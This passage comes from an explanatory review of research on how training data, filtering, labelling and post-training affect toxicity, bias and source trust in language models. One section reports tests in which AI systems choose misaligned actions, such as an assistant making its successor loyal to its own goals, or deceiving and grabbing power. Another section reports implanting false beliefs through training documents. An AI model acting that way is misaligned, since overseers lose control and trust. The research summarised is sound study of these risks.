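For a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, this gives 0.43. When the researchers gave the model very little data about some concepts, those concepts were more entangled than the rest, and the difference shrank as the data increased. If toxicity is rare in a corpus, its direction may overlap with that of another concept, such as informal speech, and suppressing one would then suppress the other.

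To test this on real text, the researchers pretrained versions of the small open model OLMo-1B. Every version received the same C4 text, about 20 billion tokens, plus a share of 4chan posts that rose in steps of 5% from none to 25%. They trained each version twice. Although they treat C4 as clean, it contains a little toxic text, so even the model trained without 4chan posts saw some abuse.

Models recognised toxic text steadily better as the share of 4chan in their training data rose, when tested on ToxiGen, a collection of hateful and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. Li and colleagues also trained probes on the models' attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, to measure how well each head distinguished toxic from harmless statements. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained on 25% 4chan data than in the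 model trained on none. There was a larger increase in the number of heads that were especially accurate.

Output also became more toxic. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10% 4chan data. Perspective scored toxicity from 0 to 100 on the models' continuations of two sets of prompts. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text (lower is better). Steering shifted the activations of 30 attention heads away from toxicity.

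| Model | Steering | Toxicity (ToxiGen) | Toxicity (*RealToxicityPrompts*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

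Without steering, the 4chan model was better than the clean model at recognising abuse and also wrote more of it, with toxicity rising from 31 to 46 on *RealToxicityPrompts*. Steering at any strength made it write less abuse than the clean model did.

Strong steering, however, raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61 and the clean model's by only 0.28, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar loss than at equal steering strength. The 4chan model's loss under medium steering (2.85) is close to the clean model's under strong steering (2.88). At those settings, the 4chan model still does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but its advantage on *RealToxicityPrompts* disappears (14.3 against 13.3). The 4chan model compares best under weak steering, where it matches the clean model's medium-steering result on *RealToxicityPrompts* at a lower loss and easily beats it on ToxiGen.

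Other methods showed a similar pattern. An instruction to be respectful barely changed the clean model's toxicity on *RealToxicityPrompts* (31.2 to 31.0) but cut the 4chan model's from 46.1 to 24.8. After a form of preference training, the clean model scored 29.7 and the 4chan model 13.0. But steering worked less well when 4chan supplied more than 10% of the text.

These are small models, and some of the improvement could come from suppressing the distinctive style of one message board, 4chan. Recognition and output were still clearly separate, because more abuse in the training text made the models better at recognising toxicity but also made their output more toxic. The output improved only when the researchers intervened or trained the models further.

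### Why recognition does not stop the update

During pretraining, the model outputs only probabilities for the next token, and the training software uses the prediction error to update the weights. The model has no output for skipping a page, so even if its activations identify a page as hateful with perfect accuracy, the software still updates the weights. A developer could add a step that checks whether the model classifies a page as hateful before each update, but ordinary pretraining doesn't include one.

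The objective also rewards a model for recognising abuse and then imitating it. Suppose one in ten threads on a forum is abusive, and 60% of replies in those threads are insults, compared with 1% in other threads. The table compares three models by their average loss in predicting whether the next reply will be an insult.

| Model | Insults predicted in abusive threads | Insults predicted elsewhere | Average loss (nats) |
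|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell the threads apart | 6.9% | 6.9% | 0.251 |
| Recognises abusive threads and imitates them | 60% | 1% | 0.118 |
| Recognises abusive threads and stays polite | 1% | 1% | 0.327 |

Recognising the abusive threads cuts the loss by more than half if the model uses that information to predict insults. A model that recognises them but still predicts polite text has a higher loss than one that can't tell the threads apart. To predict abuse well, a model must represent what makes a thread abusive, so pretraining tends to teach it to recognise abuse and to write it at the same time.

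Models show the same gap between recognition and learning with false statements. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues trained models on documents about an invented event, such as the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents repeatedly warned that the story was false, but after training, the models answered a broad range of questions as if Sheeran had won. When the researchers put the same documents in the context, the models recognised that the claim was false. A warning that a model understands in its context may thus do little to stop it from learning the claim in training.

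### Learning which definitions to use

An experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) suggests that training does not have to treat every source alike. The same training rule can have different effects on different texts, because each update's effect depends on what the model has already learned.

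The researchers used Pythia 2.8B and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced the people's names with meaningless aliases, so that a question might read "What did xyz do?" and its answer "Queen". Separate documents, which they called definitions, linked aliases to names, as in "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two tags, both random strings of letters. The experiment had two stages:

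1. The model trained on questions, answers and definitions. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers. Those with the unreliable tag never did, so one might say that "abc" was Socrates when the answers described somebody else.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, without any questions or answers. All of these definitions were correct, but some had the reliable tag and an equal number had the unreliable one.

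When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered more questions correctly if the definition had carried the reliable tag. The researchers describe the differences as "small but significant", and the effect persisted across 20 repetitions with different random tags. Since the tags were meaningless strings, the model could only have learned the distinction in the first stage. When the researchers made each tag right half of the time, the model stopped distinguishing between them.

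The model learned to predict reliable and unreliable definitions about equally well, so the discounting affected only how far a definition carried over into answers to questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a partial explanation in the gradients. After the first stage, a definition with the reliable tag produced an update closer in direction to those produced by questions about the same person, so learning the definition would also help with the questions. It is still unclear why training produces this alignment.

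Krasheninnikov and colleagues also gave some definitions a third tag that the model had never encountered. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on these definitions than on those with the reliable tag. It should have done worse on them if it had simply learned to favour the reliable tag, and the researchers write that they are unsure how to explain this. When they trained the model on all the data in a single stage, it did better with the reliable tag than with the new one.

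They also acknowledge that they used only toy datasets. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, ran a more realistic check with Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model that had already been through post-training. They trained it on 40,000 model-written documents that supported a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Then they revised the documents to attribute the claim to well-known experts and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. The model learned the claim equally well in all three cases. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

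Within each version of the documents, every source supported the same claim. The experiment therefore didn't test how a model learns when a credible source contradicts a dubious one, a situation closer to the first stage of Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. For now, the evidence shows that a model can learn to discount a source during training, at least in an artificial setting, but not that ordinary pretraining makes models discount 4chan.

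### Junk text and the names of sources

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) provides a second line of evidence. It measured how many facts a model could store when most of its training text was useless. The text consisted of generated biographies of invented people. An eighth of the training tokens came from a limited set of "useful" biographies, each of which appeared at least 100 times. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom appeared less than once on average, so the model could learn almost nothing about them.

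The table shows how much less the model learned from the useful biographies than a model trained on them 100 times without any junk. For the last column, the researchers put the same special token at the start of every useful biography.

| Times the model met each useful biography | Junk, no marker | Junk, useful text marked |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Up to 20 times less | 2 times less |
| 300 | 3 times less | No loss |
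| 600 | 1.5 times less | Not reported |
| 1,000 | 1.3 times less | Not reported |

Nobody told the model what the special token meant. Its only clue was that learning marked text helped, because that text came up again, while learning unmarked text did not. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that a web address such as "wikipedia.org" could serve as a natural marker. But *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that models usually pretrain on documents without details of their origin, so they have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style.

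The kind of junk also mattered. When it came from only 1,000 people, so that the same facts were often repeated, it did no damage to the useful knowledge. The harm came from text that was both useless and unpredictable, like the serial numbers of random products on a shopping site.

### Useless text and harmful text

In both experiments, training rewarded the model for favouring text that helped it predict other text. The reliable tag marked definitions that matched answers elsewhere in the data, and the special token marked biographies that the model would see again. Neither experiment involved harmful text, since the junk biographies were innocuous and a false statement about Cleopatra's identity is not offensive.

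Learning abuse and stereotypes often helps a model predict text. Insults are repetitive, and the same few accusations against a minority turn up on thousands of pages, so learning one page makes the next easier to predict. Suppose 900 pages in a corpus repeat a stereotype about a nationality and 100 careful pages contradict it. A model that favoured text that agreed with the rest of its data would give more weight to the 900, and might even learn to treat the careful pages as unreliable.

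Krasheninnikov and colleagues hope that developers could use the effect against misinformation by teaching a model which sources to rely on. But they similarly warn that conspiracy theories, common misunderstandings, and biases that are widespread or even dominant in society could also look consistent.

Insults are also harder to discount than false statements. To discount "Cleopatra lived in Leeds", a model only has to keep it from affecting answers about Cleopatra. But "You're a moron and everybody here hates you" contains hardly any factual claim to discount. The model learns a way of talking from it, and could learn that equally well from a source even if it had learned to ignore every factual claim the source made.

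### Weighing sources in the context

Models can do much more to weigh a source when the text is in the context, because they can consider who said what within a single answer. Several studies from 2026 tested how well they do this.

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log of river forecasts by two villagers, one of whom had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. All six models gave the more accurate villager's new forecast more credence than the other's, by 15 to 41 points on a 100-point scale. Five also gave 18 to 30 points more credence to that villager's natural explanations of local events, such as goat pens causing a fever. For spiritual explanations, such as ghosts causing a fever, the difference was below 6 points. So models can use a source's track record, and most apply it only to subjects where it seems relevant.

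Models do much worse with real news outlets, whose track records aren't in the context. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a particular news site had given a different figure and asked again. Over nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change in the answer had almost no correlation with the site's reliability (0.03). The correlation with its popularity was slightly higher but still tiny (0.07).

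The models had some knowledge of which sites were reliable. When the researchers asked them to rate each site before answering, the ratings matched established reliability scores moderately well, with a correlation of 0.41. But the changes in the models' answers followed those ratings only partly (0.46, where 1 would mean that the more reliable a model rated a site, the more it always changed its answer). Here too, recognising a bad source and discounting it were separate abilities. Larger and newer models in the study were no better than others at weighing sources, though the newest was GPT-5 and current models may do better.

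Broad types of source have a clearer effect. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting claims about an invented person or place, each attributed to an invented source. Most of the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and both over private individuals and social media users. This is compatible with the results for news sites, because a source's name can show that it is a government agency, while a model has to know already how reliable a particular newspaper is. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, also found that source labels substantially affected which news articles models selected, and that instructions to avoid bias did little to change this.

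Schuster and colleagues also found that repetition could reverse the models' preference for a government source over a social media user. When they showed the user's version twice and the government's once, all the models switched to the user's version, even though both copies came from the same user. When two different users backed the claim but it appeared only once, the government kept most of its advantage. How often the text appeared mattered more than how many people supported it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original preference.

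### How people read abuse

A content moderator can read hundreds of hateful posts in a day without adopting their views or style. Moderators know why they are reading, remember that strangers wrote the posts, and had their own opinions before they started. Even young children are selective about whom they learn from. In research that Guan summarises, preschoolers preferred to learn new words from people who had named familiar objects correctly.

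People aren't fully protected from this either. Schuster and colleagues compare their result to the illusory truth effect, in which people rate a statement as more accurate after a single repetition, sometimes even when they have reason to doubt its source.

The comparison with a moderator works best for a trained assistant that has a hateful post in its context. It can describe the post, condemn it and leave it out of its reply, all without any change to its weights. Pretraining is more like making an actor rehearse a bigot's lines until he can repeat them word for word. The model has to predict the post's exact words rather than judge them, and the training software adjusts its weights whenever it gives those words too little probability.

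An actor can rehearse a part without changing their own opinions, but a model starts pretraining with only random weights, so it has no earlier values with which to judge the first text it learns from. Any value-like traits it later acquires are stored in the same weights that training continues to change. During pretraining, only the developer can decide to remove a text, whereas a person can put down a book they find repellent.

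## How much do filtering, labelling and later training change?

If models copy abuse because the training objective doesn't distinguish good text from bad, developers who add that distinction should get less abuse. They can delete toxic documents before training, label documents or add better ones during it, and reward polite answers afterwards. Each method should reduce only the kinds of content it targets, so a filter built to catch insults should leave politely worded stereotypes in place.

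### Deleting toxic documents

Welbl and colleagues trained a model on C4. It produced fewer toxic texts than GPT-2 unless the prompt was toxic. They also trained separate models on three smaller versions of C4, each made by deleting every document above a certain Perspective toxicity score. The table gives each model's chance of producing at least one toxic text in 25 attempts.

| Documents deleted | Share of C4 left | No prompt | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts |
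|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| None, but a classifier checks the output | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |

Deleting more documents mostly reduced toxicity further, as we would expect if outputs follow the data. But after the strictest filter deleted 78% of the corpus, the model still wrote something toxic for 41% of the toxic prompts. More than 99% of the documents that filter deleted were not toxic by the usual standard, a score of 0.5 or higher, which only 0.6% of C4's documents meet.

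For the last row, Welbl and colleagues left the corpus unfiltered and had a separate classifier check the output. The model wrote up to four drafts of each text, and the software returned the first one that the classifier considered safe, or the least toxic one if none was. This reduced toxicity more than deleting 78% of the corpus did, even though the model itself had learned as much abuse as before.

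Filtering also made the model less capable. When trained on the most strictly filtered data, it predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss rose by 7% on the least toxic test documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones, and a probe trained on its activations was slightly worse at detecting toxicity.

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found the same trade-off in a larger set of experiments, with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. Models pretrained on heavily filtered text wrote the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity, even after further training on labelled examples. Models pretrained on text with the *least* toxic documents removed were the best at identifying it, which fits the later finding that 4chan posts improve recognition. The strictest filter also lowered scores on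 general questions by 2.7% on average, though part of that drop may come from having 39% less text.

In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, a filter that favoured documents resembling Wikipedia and books improved models' scores on most tasks but also made them write more toxic text. Books were among the best-written sources in the Pile, the researchers' second corpus, and also the most toxic. Removing books, about 7% of the data, lowered toxic output by about 6%, while removing social media, about 1% of the data, made almost no difference. The researchers trained only one model on each version of the data, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

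A threshold from one study can't safely be applied to another. Deleting everything above 0.5 removed 24% of C4 in Longpre and colleagues' study, but Welbl and colleagues counted only 0.6% of documents above that threshold. Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 without its original word filter, which may explain part of the gap.

### What filters delete by mistake

A filter passes its errors on to the model. When trained on unfiltered data, Welbl and colleagues' model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors equally well. Filtering the data made it worse at both, but more so for actresses. Among the ethnic groups they compared, the model had been best at predicting text about Hispanic Americans, and those predictions worsened the most. It already predicted tweets in African American English poorly, and filtering worsened those predictions more than it did for other tweets.

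Filtering also made Perspective scores a less reliable measure of the output's toxicity. After the strongest measures against toxicity, human raters judged most high-scoring texts harmless. About 30% of the supposedly toxic texts from the most heavily filtered model contained the word "gay".

Newer filters have similar problems. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited two word lists and two classifiers that developers have used or could use to clean training data, testing them on Common Crawl sentences that mentioned a person's gender or origin. Automatic systems flagged one sentence that human annotators would have kept, which described a character in a story as "the African-American drag queen" and a likely stand-in for the activist Sylvia Rivera.

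The starkest results came from a list of sexual vocabulary that Google's researchers had used to build the original C4. Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, this list flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61% for women, 47% for men and 99% for Central Americans. They don't show what share of all web sentences about each group the list would remove.

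The gaps are also hard to interpret. A list of sexual words flags pornography, which may name some groups more often than others. If so, the filter would correctly remove many of the sentences naming those groups, but it would also delete health advice and film reviews that use the same words. A slur list in the same audit flagged sentences about transgender people slightly less often than sentences about cisgender people, because it contained few slurs against transgender people.

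Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged, which gives some idea of how often the filters overreached. Stranisci and colleagues had chosen many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so the figure would probably be lower for an ordinary sample. It is also a rough estimate at best, because there were only two annotators and they agreed with each other on 85% of the decisions.

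The filters also missed some harmful text. Among about 257,000 sentences that none of them had flagged, a moderation model classed 2,948 as toxic or degrading to some group. A stricter threshold would catch more of these but would also delete even more text by and about minorities.

### Why a subject is easier to delete than a manner of speaking

Deleting documents works much better when the aim is to keep a model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) deleted the 8–9% of documents that contained terms linked to dangerous biology. The resulting models performed poorly on the subject and showed no loss of general ability, though they could still use such information when it appeared in their context.

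Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, went further and filtered single tokens. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained a classifier to mark medical words and phrases. A page about growing lettuce could then keep everything except its sentence about food poisoning. In one version, the model still reads the marked tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. Ordinary pretraining has no way to skip a passage like this, but here a separate classifier decides what to skip. Another version also replaces the marked tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

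The version with placeholders worked best. A model with 1.8 billion parameters trained this way did no better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, while its scores on unrelated subjects held up. An ordinary model needed only about 1/7,000 of the computing power to predict medical text equally well. Deleting whole documents had a much smaller effect, with an ordinary model needing about 1/30 of the computing power.

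Medical knowledge is much easier to remove by filtering than rudeness is. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific facts are precise and come from a small part of the corpus, so a model that never reads them can't work them out. Being rude takes no precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford add that a model trained without toxic documents has still read the words they contain in other contexts. For example, it could learn every word of "You're a moron and everybody here hates you" from novels and court reports, and the grammar from "You're a genius and everybody here loves you".

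Rathi and Radford found some evidence for their explanation. Probes could separate medical from non-medical words almost as well in the filtered models as in unfiltered ones, but in the filtered models they struggled to separate neurology from infectious disease. The filtered models had apparently learned only to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That distinction was enough for later training to build on. When the researchers taught the models to decline medical questions, the one trained with placeholders declined about twice as often as an unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. But familiarity does not help a model tell a threat from a joke that uses the same words.

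Both explanations are hypotheses, since neither team filtered the same corpus once by subject and once by toxicity and compared the results. If the explanations are right, stereotypes should be especially hard to filter out. A stereotype is a claim, like a medical fact, but it appears in a huge number of polite documents that a sensible filter would keep.

### Labelling text instead of deleting it

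Korbak and colleagues marked every training sentence "good" or "bad" and later prompted the model for "good" text. This cut toxicity more than tenfold without removing any training data. The markers were ordinary tokens, so training used the usual next-token loss.

The method works because a model learns separate proportions for every context it can tell apart, and the marker creates two contexts out of one. Take the phrase that writers continue with hostility in 100 of 1,000 texts. Suppose the classifier labels 90 of the hostile continuations "bad", and also 45 of the 900 harmless ones by mistake. Then 865 continuations have the "good" label, and 10 of them are hostile. The best prediction after "good" is therefore

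10 / 865 ≈ 1.2%,

and after "bad" it is 90 / 135, or about 67%. If the developer supplies no marker, the model picks one itself in the proportions of the data, and the overall rate of hostility is 10% again.

Deleting the 135 "bad" texts would also have brought the rate down to 1.2%, but the model would have learned nothing from them, including the 45 harmless ones. In Korbak and colleagues' toxicity experiment, labelling offered a better compromise than deletion or any other method they tried. It combined low toxicity with predictions close to those of the much larger GPT-3, and they used that closeness as a rough measure of ability.

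The timing of the labels also mattered. Models trained with labels from the start were much less toxic than models that had ordinary pretraining first and labels only for the last 1.6 billion, or the last 330 million, of their 3.3 billion tokens. These models had only 124 million parameters, however, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to present-day assistants.

Labelling relies on a classifier that reflects the developer's judgement, and the classifier's errors carry over to the model. If it labels African American English "bad", a model asked for "good" text will avoid the dialect, much as it would if a filter had removed the dialect from the training data. Toxicity labels also do nothing about politely worded stereotypes, which are labelled "good".

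### Adding good examples

Developers can also change the proportions in a corpus by adding text. The clearest comparison between adding and deleting concerns how AI systems behave rather than insults or stereotypes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns to misbehave from stories and articles about AI systems misbehaving. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and gave them 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI assistant two actions. In one question, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

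The researchers trained one model on an ordinary corpus. For another, they deleted text about AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9% of documents. They trained two more on the ordinary corpus plus specially written documents, which added about 1%. In one model's added documents, AI systems facing such choices behaved badly, and in the other's they behaved well. The researchers wrote these documents to match the situations in about two-thirds of the questions and kept the remaining questions as a check.

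| Training text | Bad action chosen, matched questions | Bad action chosen, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI deleted | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples did far more than deleting the existing discussion, and it worked just as well on questions that the new documents did not cover. The training objective helps to explain this. If a corpus contains 60 stories in which an AI betrays people and 40 in which it doesn't, deleting nine-tenths of both kinds leaves the proportions unchanged, while adding 500 stories with good endings reduces the share with betrayals from 60% to 10%. Tice and colleagues note that their filtered model was trained on hardly any text about AI in such situations, so it had no good examples to learn from either. The added documents often described the AI considering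 the bad action before rejecting it.

A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half of the time, so the 45% for the ordinary corpus is closer to chance than to a consistent preference for bad actions. The models also only had to choose between two written options, and the researchers trained each model only once. The good examples lowered the models' average score on seven ability tests by two to four points. They also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on narrow bad examples.

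A similar method reduced bias in the experiments that added gender-swapped sentences or changed pronouns late in training. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between deleting bad documents and adding good examples on this scale for insults or stereotypes. Adding examples is attractive for these problems because a developer doesn't need to find every bad document, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good example.

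Good examples can also work when added late in training. When Tice and colleagues added them only in an extra stage at the end, about 1% of base-model training, the model chose the bad action in 15% of cases after post-training. It did so in 13% of cases when they spread ten times as many good examples throughout training.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing more directly. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Their safety material consisted of harmful web pages rewritten to explain the harm and conversations in which an assistant declines a dangerous request. In some versions, they also scattered a warning marker through harmful text. They introduced the material at the start, after 20% or 60% of pretraining, or not at all, and trained the models only on safe documents until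 then.

With ordinary sampling, the base models never trained on the material were the least safe, in that they most readily continued harmful requests. Those trained on it only after the first 20% or 60% of training were the safest. So a model trained on nothing harmful can still go along with a harmful request, perhaps because it has never learned what is wrong with such requests.

The best time to introduce the warning marker changed when the researchers used it to choose the output, with models trained with the marker from the start now doing best. Software had the model write ten drafts in parallel, checked the probability the model gave to the marker coming next in each, and dropped the half with the highest probabilities. Probes also separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in the models trained with the marker from the start. As with the two-run method that Schick and colleagues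 applied to GPT-2, the model's recognition of harm affected its output because outside software used it.

Starting later also reduces the total amount of safety material, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of timing. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make the models safer. But their error bars for ordinary sampling only show variation across repeated outputs from the same models, so training the models again might reverse the ranking of the 20% and 60% starts.

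### What post-training leaves in place

Preference training can make hostile replies much rarer than hostile text is in the corpus, but it doesn't seem to erase what the model learned there. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared the internals of GPT-2 before and after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model. Certain components of the original network pushed the output towards toxic words. After DPO, the model wrote much less toxic text, yet those components had hardly changed. Small changes elsewhere had shifted the model's activations so that those components were activated less often.

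Once the toxic reply is improbable, preference training puts little pressure on the model to change further, and the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model favours the smallest change that works. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 paper in which Jain and colleagues call such a change a "wrapper" around abilities that survive underneath. In GPT-2, preference training mostly made abuse less likely without removing the model's ability to write it. GPT-2 is small and old, though, and more extensive training may change the underlying abilities more in newer models.

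Differences in pretraining can outlast identical post-training. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, with more than two million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. When they instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the ordinary corpus still chose the bad action in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. Even the model trained with added bad examples did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that post-training may correct behaviour more easily when a model has learned to represent that behaviour clearly. The researchers behind the 4chan study explained their results the same way.

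Post-training also has the most effect on the kinds of cases its examples cover. Tice and colleagues used safety examples that were mainly about toxicity and dangerous requests, but they tested for deception and grabbing power. The model with good examples in its pretraining became slightly worse on that test after post-training. Companies post-train their assistants far more extensively, so the mismatch may be smaller for them. Tice and colleagues leave open whether the influence of pretraining would survive such training.

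Results for social bias are just as uneven. Post-training barely changed the stereotype scores of OLMo 2 1B, but in OLMo 7B it shifted occupations from mostly male to mostly female. A developer can evidently change how a model portrays nurses and plumbers without making it fairer in general.

### Prejudice that post-training misses

A bias is harder to train away if it appears only when nobody mentions the group. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested for such bias by comparing what language models associated with Black people when a prompt named them and when it only contained African American English. In this dialect, "she be working late" means that she usually works late. A reader may infer the writer's race from such a sentence, even without any mention of race.

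According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models' stereotypes were comparatively positive when the text named African Americans, but their judgements turned negative when only the dialect hinted at race. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models trained with human feedback, which gave polite or uniformly favourable descriptions of Black people when the text named the group.

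Raters who see one or two replies at a time are unlikely to catch prejudice against a dialect. If an assistant politely describes the writer of a job application in African American English as careless, the rater sees only an opinion about one person. The prejudice shows up when somebody compares that reply with the reply to the same application in standard English, and ordinary preference data contains no such pairs.

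Filtering and later training can make the bias worse. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites estimates that African American English accounts for only 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major training corpora, partly because filters delete so much of it. It also cites a study in which reward models were on average 4% less accurate on text in the dialect, often gave it lower scores and steered conversations towards standard English.

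Companies have replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several times, so we can't infer the size of the gap in today's assistants from those models. Asking a new assistant for its opinion of Black Americans would not show whether the gap remains, because post-training has improved answers to that question. A tester has to submit the same letter, complaint or job application many times in both dialects and compare the assistant's conclusions about the writer.
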